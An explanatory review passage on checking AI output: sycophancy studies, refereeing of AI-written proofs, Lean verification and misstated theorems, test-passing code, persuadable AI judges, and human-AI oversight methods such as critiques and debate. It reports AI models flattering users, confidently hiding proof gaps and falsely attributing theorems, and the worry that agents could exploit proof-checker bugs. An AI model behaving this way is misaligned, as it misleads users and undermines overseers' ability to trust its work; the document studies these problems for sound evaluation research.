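The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment were small even in 2024, and GPT-4o is also several generations old, but sycophancy apparently persists in newer models. In November 2026, Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") reported on a study by Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford. They repeated the original prompts from 50 widely cited findings about language models' behaviour on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, after about 16 months on average. Three had become stronger, including sycophancy.

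That result shows an increase in sycophancy but doesn't prove that human ratings caused it, because developers have changed much else about their models since 2024. It also doesn't show whether people now miss more factual errors, which is what Wen and colleagues measured.

How often users encounter sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier detected sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. This may be because raters often have no agreed right answer to check advice on these two subjects against, but Anthropic's figures do not establish the reason.

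OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes an experiment in which context from earlier interactions made four of five models more agreeable. A condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. An evaluator who tests a model in a new account, with no stored profile, may therefore see less sycophancy than regular users do.

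## What do proof checkers and tests catch that readers miss, and the reverse?

Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, so evaluators also need checks that don't depend on how convincing an answer is. The strictest is mathematical proof, which guarantees its conclusion if every step is valid, however awkwardly it reads. In formal verification, someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a computer checks each step. Most mathematicians still rely on colleagues to read their proofs, so there is evidence about both methods.

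### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. For its second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) collected ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages, and ran four AI systems on them without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call publicly available models many times and combine the results. Teams at UCLA and Princeton built one each, and ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built one together.

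In June 2026, 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee the solutions. Each solution had a random animal name, so the referees did not know which system had written it. Two or three of them read each one and chose a grade:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining objections are about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors, all easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant work.
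- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions were to choose minor if they would trust a specialist to repair the error without anyone checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, even if its writing or citations were terrible. The first two grades therefore mean that the mathematics was right or very nearly right.

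The editors combined the referees' reports into one verdict for each solution:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. (The first system produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and timeouts damaged the Princeton run.)

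Referees of the same proof mostly agreed. The editors' summaries mention no proof that one referee passed and another failed, and the disagreements they describe are between neighbouring grades. One solution got "flawless" from one referee and "minor revisions" from another. The referees of a second solution agreed that it had a gap but debated whether it needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The solution presented a claim as a known fact, but one of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after much thought they had only some ideas about how to prove it.

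The referees agreed much more closely than the three academics who scored chatbots' answers. This may be partly because the referees worked in the same place and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics. Their agreement doesn't prove they were right. The organisers had a human proof of each result but no independent verdict on each AI proof, so comparing the referees' verdicts would not reveal an error they all missed.

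### What the referees noticed

The AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and skim over the hardest ones. One of ChatGPT's solutions quoted a theorem that it falsely attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the result ChatGPT had to prove, and the rest of the argument followed trivially from it. All three referees noticed the false attribution, which they could do only by knowing the paper or looking it up.

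In another solution, about an equation for heat flow with random disturbances, ChatGPT cited a result that holds at almost every starting point as if it held at every one. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and ChatGPT called it the "key point" of the solution. The editors remark that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

Referees caught some errors with a quick test. The Princeton system began one solution with two inequalities about four-dimensional rectangles. A referee noticed that enlarging the rectangles by a factor *c* would multiply the left sides by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵, so the inequalities could not hold at every size. In another case, the referees built a counterexample to a lemma, an intermediate result on which the whole proof depended.

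Five of the 19 rejected solutions contained an admission that they were incomplete, so they were easy to reject. One of the others proved a weaker theorem than the one in the problem. A reader who checked only whether each step followed from the last could miss this.

The referees also raised objections unrelated to whether a proof is correct. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two even reused the paper's labels for points without citing it. They passed because their mathematics was right, but Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human author would have faced an accusation of plagiarism. A proof checker would not have raised this objection, because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

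### Why the first round was hard to judge

First Proof's organisers introduced formal refereeing because of problems with the first round, in February 2026. In that round, they published ten problems and gave companies and the public a week to solve them, with only an online message board for discussing the answers. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that they found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. Google's system appeared to have solved six problems, but experts disagreed about whether one of those proofs was valid.

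Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the errors were hard to find because the models wrote confidently even when they were wrong, overstated the real results they cited, and buried crucial mistakes in tedious calculations. Abouzaid said that some were mistakes no human who understood the vocabulary would make.

His remark suggests why expertise can mislead here. A mathematician who uses advanced terms correctly has usually mastered the basics, so a referee of human work can safely spend little time checking them. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, correct use of advanced vocabulary is a reliable cue for human authors, but it is less reliable for a model that can use the vocabulary correctly and still get something basic wrong.

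Reading at this standard also takes a lot of expert time. Thirty referees working for two days is 60 person-days, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 solutions.

### One sign error, three papers

In October 2026, OpenAI released far more proofs than the First Proof referees could have read. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Refereeing all 722 manuscripts at a day and a half each would take about 1,100 days of expert time.

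OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A referee who read only one of the other two and took the construction as given could have found every step valid. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expects more errors to emerge.

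About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that the three withdrawn papers had none. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it appears, because the three papers shared one error, and a manuscript picked at random would have had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code. A fairer comparison would count the errors that people eventually find in the manuscripts with Lean code and in those without it.

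Other fields face the same shortage of reviewers. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira describe using groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

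### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Mathematicians usually build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it, so an author cannot skip a step by writing that it follows from "standard arguments". The kernel also checks the last line of a long calculation exactly as it checks the first, so a sign error is no more likely to get through at the end.

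Lean lets an author build on a claim without proving it, either by declaring it as a new axiom or by marking the gap in its proof with the word "sorry". ChatGPT's non-existent theorem could have entered a Lean proof that way. An evaluator therefore has to check that the finished proof doesn't rely on such assumptions, which software can do automatically. LeanEval, a public site for testing AI systems on formal proofs, rejects submissions with additional axioms.

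The kernel can also have bugs, which could let it accept an invalid proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents became very good at finding these bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent do this unless someone had asked it to.

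Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. A user can now check the same proof with several independently written kernels, on the principle that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. One new kernel, con-leche, comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, which Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. It can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

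Checking a proof with another kernel probably helps more than giving it to another reader, because readers tend to overlook the same gaps, whereas programmers can write kernels separately and in different languages.

Formal verification used to take too long for most research. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that it could take months or years of expert effort even with AI assistance. By November, Taylor (2026) was offering instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model could use to verify their own results.

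What proof checkers can catch depends on the field. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) took 207 papers from that leading journal and rated how hard it would be just to state each paper's main result in Lean, from 1 to 5. They gave 74 papers a 4 or 5 and formalised none of those. In symplectic geometry, for example, Lean's library Mathlib lacks so many definitions that stating a theorem is often practically impossible, although a human referee can read such a paper today.

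### A misstated theorem

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement at its head. It cannot guarantee that the statement means what its author intended.

Here is an invented example. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose an AI system announces a proof, checked in Lean, of this statement:

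```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) :
  ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n - p - q = 0
```

In words, for every even number *n* greater than 2, there are primes *p* and *q* such that *n* − *p* − *q* = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, this means *n* = *p* + *q*, and a mathematician reading quickly would probably approve the statement.

But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and in Lean a natural-number subtraction that would go below zero gives zero. So 10 − 7 − 11 = 0 is true in Lean, because 10 − 7 is 3 and 3 − 11 is 0. Any two large enough primes work, so the statement follows easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes and has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. The proof would be valid in Lean, but the announcement would be false.

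Replacing the equation with *n* = *p* + *q* fixes the problem. A reader has to know that subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, or try a case, to notice the problem. For example, 11 is not a sum of two primes, yet 11 − 7 − 5 = 0 in Lean, so the original equation does not mean that *n* is the sum of *p* and *q*.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes programs that check for this kind of trap. They flag subtractions that might go below zero, unless they can prove that the theorem's assumptions prevent it. They also check for divisions by zero, which give zero in Lean, and for contradictory assumptions, which make a theorem trivially true because it applies to nothing. These programs are consistent and take little effort to run, but they can't determine what an author meant, so a person still has to decide whether the formal and informal statements match.

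*EconCSLib* (2026), a project in economics and computer science, tries to make the comparison easier for the reader. It displays the paper's statement beside the Lean version and an AI's translation of the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics. The AI translates without access to the paper, so a mismatch can expose an error. This would work badly for the Goldbach example, because a literal translation would give "*n* − *p* − *q* = 0", which looks correct to a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction.

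A theorem's meaning also depends on the definitions it uses, and an error in one of them can be several files away from the theorem. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that lists the definitions a person has to read. It leaves out anything used only in the proof, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. Reading the listed definitions can take much less reading than refereeing a whole proof, but a person still has to do it.

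Even famous results need human review. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Formalising and checking the proof in Lean took 17 hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that the human review still included confirming that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

### Who finds the misstatements?

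Browning and colleagues offer unusually good evidence about what careful readers miss. They spent ten months writing 50 of the *Annals* theorems in Lean by hand. Their team, which included mathematicians from a range of fields with experience of Lean, reviewed every statement in depth for missing assumptions, wrong edge cases and differences from the paper. They then had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 audit each statement twice and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol audit it once.

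The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements, all of which had already passed human review. In another seven cases, the Lean version matched the paper, but the paper's theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption. The audits found no mathematically important problems in the remaining 32.

Nearly all the slips in the papers were trivial. In one theorem, a certain probability is supposed to be no greater than a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ measures the size of the sets involved. This fails when ℓ is 1, because the logarithm is then zero and the probability is always greater than zero. The paper omitted the condition that ℓ must be at least 2. An expert reader supplies that condition without noticing, much as the evaluators of chatbots' answers seem to have filled in missing steps. This usually does no harm in mathematics, since the author would agree with the correction,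 but it means that peer reviewers had approved a statement that was not literally true.

We can't calculate the human reviewers' miss rate from these numbers, because Browning and colleagues do not report how many mistakes the reviewers caught before the audits. We also can't tell from them how many mistakes the AI models missed. People have found no further mistakes since the release, and by 2 October 2026 LeanEval had accepted proofs of 40 of the statements. A proof establishes that a statement is true, but the Goldbach example shows that a true statement may still not be the intended one.

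Misstatements are common elsewhere too. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, had accepted 511 corrections to misstatements by the same date. That is about one for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one correction.

In another project, people caught three false statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own checks. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, report on about 500 hours of supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it formalised statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on some data will do on new data. One of the false statements used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve. A rectangle as high as the curve's starting point covers that area if the curve only falls, but this curve could also rise.

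The AI kept reporting that it could not complete the proofs and proposed increasingly drastic ways of restructuring them. It did not conclude that the statements were wrong, which a person discovered by constructing counterexamples.

Zhang and colleagues describe three cases in which the AI tried to prove a false statement. Their description suggests that Lean never accepted a proof, and that the AI was stuck because none existed. This is less alarming than what they call the most dangerous failure they met, the successful proof of a false statement. Lean prevented the error, but the failed attempts didn't show whether the statement was false or just difficult. Zhang and colleagues advise having a person review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if the attempts keep failing.

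The two projects don't establish whether people or AI models are better at finding misstatements, because Opus 4.5 is older than the models that audited the *Annals* theorems and was checking its own work, while they were checking someone else's. The person in the second project found the errors by building counterexamples, and the instructions for the successful *Annals* audits similarly suggested testing special cases and trying to disprove the theorems. Either method would expose the false version of Goldbach's conjecture faster than rereading it.

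### Code that passes its tests

Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A test settles the matter for its own input and leaves the others open. If a program fails on a share *f* of all inputs, and the tests are *k* inputs drawn at random, then

chance that every test passes = (1 − *f*)^*k*

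Suppose a bank's program miscalculates repayments for loans that start on 29 February, which is one day in 1,461. Wen and colleagues' experiment used an average of 34 tests per programming problem. That many tests, with start dates chosen at random, would miss the fault about 98% of the time. A programmer who reads the code and knows about leap years might see it immediately.

The same tests reliably expose a fault that affects many inputs. If the program were wrong for 20% of loans, 34 random tests would all pass only about once in 2,000 attempts. Human evaluators can miss even larger faults, as Wen and colleagues' experiment showed.

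Tests also don't measure whether other programmers can use the code. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers found that none of it was ready to add to the projects as it stood. Even the code that passed needed an average of about 26 minutes of further work. It typically lacked adequate tests or documentation of its own, or fell short of the project's quality standards.

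SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which AI agents fix reported problems in open-source software, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers of some of those projects to review fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers are inconsistent and sometimes reject good human work too.

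These results do not mean that half of the passing code was wrong, because a maintainer may refuse a working fix that is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has. First Proof's referees similarly objected to correct proofs with bad citations. The agents also could not revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments, as human contributors normally can. Both sets of agents are older than current ones, so the share of unacceptable code may be different now. But an evaluator still can't tell from the tests alone whether code is ready to use.

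### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark score is a test result for a whole model, and it can miss the same kinds of quality. Suppose two models get the same benchmark score, and an employer asks each for a report on a dataset. Every figure in both reports is right, but one report opens with the result the reader needs and the other doesn't give it until page nine.

A benchmark with one correct answer per question would hardly measure this difference, but someone who writes such reports for a living would probably notice it immediately.

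If that person graded the two reports, the grades would still be human judgements, and a gap between them could partly reflect which model's style the grader prefers. To test this, an editor could rewrite both reports in the same style, without changing the content or its order, and people who had not seen the originals could grade the new versions. Any remaining gap would be much harder to attribute to the writing.

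## Can AI judges replace or improve human judgement?

Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model, called an AI judge, to grade a model's outputs. An AI judge can grade thousands of outputs in the time a person needs for one, and it may know more about their subject. But a convincing explanation might mislead an AI judge that only reads the output, just as it might mislead a person.

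### Explanations that win over an AI judge

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges that can interpret images. Each judge saw a medical image, a chart or a photograph, with a question about it and a proposed answer. It rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted each rating as either a rejection or an acceptance. The answers came from GPT-5.4 mini, which got 96 of the 180 questions wrong.

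The researchers kept the answers the same and changed the text that came with them. Each judge saw every answer by itself, with a plain justification, with GPT-5.4 mini's step-by-step reasoning, and with arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats. These are the average rejection rates:

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
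| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Even without an explanation, the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They found the questions hard, answering only 52.1% correctly themselves. Adding an ordinary justification misled them as much as adding a deliberately persuasive argument.

The judges' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because explanations also made them accept more right answers. The explanations changed the judges' response bias but left their sensitivity (*d′*) about the same. Using the average rates in the table, *d′* is about 0.5 without an explanation and 0.6 with a plain one. A developer who tracked only accuracy would barely notice the miss rate rising from 58% to 70%.

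Two controls suggest that the judges were persuaded by explanations that supported the particular answer they were judging. Generic text that could have accompanied any answer made them slightly more likely to reject the answer. An explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it, even when the answer was right.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive arguments. On 70 easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly by themselves, but the arguments lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

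The effect of explanations varied widely between models. Among the eight openly available judges, all fairly small, the rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 percentage points when they saw an explanation. For four of the six commercial models, it fell by between 4 and 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, though Luna rejected fewer with explanations on a separate set of images. A stronger judge may therefore be harder to mislead, but a developer would have to test the particular model. Remedies would also need testing on each model, since an instruction to judge conservatively raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by one point.

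### Right answers for wrong reasons

Developers also ask models to review their own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models could recognise bad reasoning they had written. Each model had to answer a question correctly but justify it with a wrong explanation, without hinting that anything was wrong. The instructions gave the example of answering that 2 + 2 is 4 because two and two make five. In a new prompt, the same model then had to say whether the answer was right and the reasoning wrong.

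On average, the models answered yes 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. GPT-4o always answered yes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 62% of the time, and GPT-5 only 47%. When the instructions were for reasoning with a key step missing, the average fell to 46%. AI judges may therefore have the same difficulty with omissions as people do.

These percentages don't measure how accurate the models are as judges. Nobody checked whether the reasoning was wrong, so GPT-5 may sometimes have written a sound explanation by mistake and then correctly approved it. "Yes" was also always the expected answer, so a model that tends to agree would score well without detecting anything. Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that further work needs to separate this tendency from what they want to measure.

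A model is self-consistent if it applies an idea in the same way when it writes and when it reviews. In a comparison based on 215 medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, the more self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The comparison included few models, so some other difference between them could explain this result. Still, a model's approval of its own advice is weak evidence that the advice is good, because the model may approve a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake.

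### People and models make different mistakes

An organisation can also use a model's verdicts alongside people's, which is most useful if the two make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) set out to measure whether they do. They assembled 3,957 items from eight datasets, most of them about supervising AI. Some items were about whether a household robot should carry out a task, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. Others were factual questions, reasoning puzzles or choices between two replies to a user.

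They recruited 416 crowd workers, who made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The most common answer among the three counted as the human verdict. Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Their verdicts combined like this:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
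|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the share of items where the people are right and the model is wrong the opportunity. Someone who always knew which verdict to use would achieve

accuracy of perfect selection = model's accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

Only Sonnet was right on 15.5% of items, which they call the risk. Replacing its verdict with the human one on these items would introduce an error.

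Part of the opportunity is luck, because a person who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will be right about half the time that the model is wrong. If every item were a yes-or-no question, coin tosses would produce an opportunity of about 17%, more than the workers' 12.7%. This comparison is too harsh on the workers, since many items had more than two possible answers. But some of their corrections must have been guesses, and no practical selection method could identify those.

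Some differences in the errors look systematic. Among household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. Part of this advantage comes from people's greater readiness to refuse, since they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people correctly accepted. In one set of conversations about insider trading, Sonnet made 31 false accusations of deception that people avoided, but people missed four deceptive messages that Sonnet caught.

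Pairing a model with a second model would have helped less than pairing it with people. On the 3,163 items reserved for testing, perfect selection between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would reach 74.9% accuracy. Perfect selection between the people and one model would reach 78.1% with Gemini and 79.1% with Sonnet. The people were slightly less accurate than either model, but the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with the people's errors.

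### Assistance that spreads the model's errors

Shi and colleagues hoped that AI assistance would make the people more accurate without losing this independence. They tried two methods:

- **Candidate answers.** Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short argument for each. Workers saw them in random order, with no sign of which one Sonnet preferred, and chose the final answer.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, which workers could edit. Workers answered the rest. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined everything into an answer for the worker to review.

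These are the shares of verdicts that were right:

| | No help | Candidate answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

With candidate answers, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points (see table), or about 30 verdicts, because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. On the roughly 1,373 items that Sonnet got wrong (34.7% of 3,957), people's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, a loss of about 220 correct verdicts. On the other 2,584 items, which Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points, a gain of about 190.

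This makes the verdicts less useful to someone who already has Sonnet's answers, because the 190 new right verdicts are on items Sonnet had right, while the 220 lost ones were chances to correct it. The opportunity to correct Sonnet falls from 12.7% to about 7%, and the accuracy of perfect selection falls from 78% to about 72%. Subtasks had a similar effect, with about 210 corrections lost and 290 right verdicts gained.

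People rarely chose a better answer even when it was on a list of alternatives in front of them. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the choices between replies, which is worse than picking at random. In one conversation, a chatbot gave a user a statement that assumed the user was male, then said that it had no information about the user's gender. The dataset labels the second message deceptive, and all three unaided workers agreed. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates decided that it was not deceptive, although the list included the right reading.

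The subtasks left people with little to do. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the worker to answer. This method could also create errors that the model had not made. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a puzzle about birth years, but workers saw only its answers to the smaller questions. Three workers each relied on a different answer, and each named a different wrong director.

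The most worrying result for anyone who relies on people to stop an AI agent is that groups with assistance were worse at recognising unsafe plans. Unaided groups judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe household plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for groups given candidate answers and 84.9% for groups given subtasks. The miss rate therefore rose from about 10% to 19% and 15%. People became more accurate on safe plans, which suggests that the assistance made them more willing to approve plans in general. However, only 11 people provided the unaided judgements for this dataset, so a few unusually careful workers could account for much of the difference.

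### Choosing between the verdicts

An organisation could have people judge without AI help and use software to choose between their verdict and the model's. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing. One took the verdict given with more confidence, another took the people's verdict when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third used both confidence scores to predict which verdict was more likely to be right.

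They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment to that measure, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they credited each combination with whichever rule did best on the test items, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better of the two sources. This comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know beforehand which source is better. Across all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unaided people was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Perfect selection would have gained about 12 points.

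The rules failed because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 73% of comparisons, and agreement among the three people was higher for the right answer in only 64%. Confident errors were especially hard to catch. On unsafe household tasks, for example, one rule missed 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

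Asking a model to read each question and choose who should answer worked no better. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini a list of the kinds of question on which people had outperformed AI in an earlier study. Following its choices was about one point less accurate than using its own answers alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns from the earlier study apparently did not carry over to these tasks.

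### How far these results apply

Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. The people who had assistance may have differed from those who didn't, so the comparison doesn't prove that the assistance caused the lost corrections. However, the same pattern appeared with both methods, and a general difference in ability would not easily explain why assisted people did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right.

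The two methods also used different models, so the results can't show whether candidate answers or subtasks are the better method. On the factual questions, the models that provided the benchmark answers could search the web, but the assistants could not. This probably contributed to the 26.3-point fall in accuracy with candidate answers on one factual dataset. On a small dataset about fairness, both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

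The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for models. They excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, including two on which it scored about 96%. People can raise accuracy by no more than the model's error rate, which is four points for a model that is right 96% of the time. The raters were crowd workers, and specialists might correct more of a model's errors and give up fewer of those corrections when they see its advice.

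AI assistance might work better if it showed people the evidence but not the conclusion. Shi and colleagues cite *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), in which people checking facts relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking for a person's judgement before showing advice, though other experiments with that approach have had mixed results.

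### Written critiques

A model can also point out possible flaws and leave the verdict to a person. *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 46.1% of the time, and people answering by themselves did worse. People were right 53.1% of the time when they critiqued the model's answers, and 56.3% when they critiqued its critiques of answers. The model's own critiques were right 47.7% of the time.

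People could therefore improve on a model that was better than they were at the original task. But they were still wrong over 40% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than current models. It made many errors for people to find, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much critiques would help with a model that rarely makes a mistake.

Critiques may also make reviewers less independent. In a feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but the narrower range is what one would expect if the critique had drawn everyone towards the same opinion. An editor might then mistake the critique's influence for independent agreement among the reviewers.

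### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges the debate. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. If so, a judge who couldn't find an error alone could still recognise it once the opposing model pointed it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments on debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Later work with AI judges found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

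Many of these experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse with the adviser, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the adviser caused many of their errors in the 2023 experiment by obscuring the relevant evidence. But a real adviser would usually argue for its own best answer. A judge who always accepts that answer will be right as often as the adviser, which can be hard to beat.

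In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore used a more realistic adviser, GPT-4. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always correct. All participants could discuss the questions with GPT-4, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made participants more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall.

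In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half also received guidance from GPT-4 on what to check. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 study in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. In the reanalysis, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not.

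More recent experiments have found benefits from debate itself. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single adviser. The largest drop with the adviser was among people who had started with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%.

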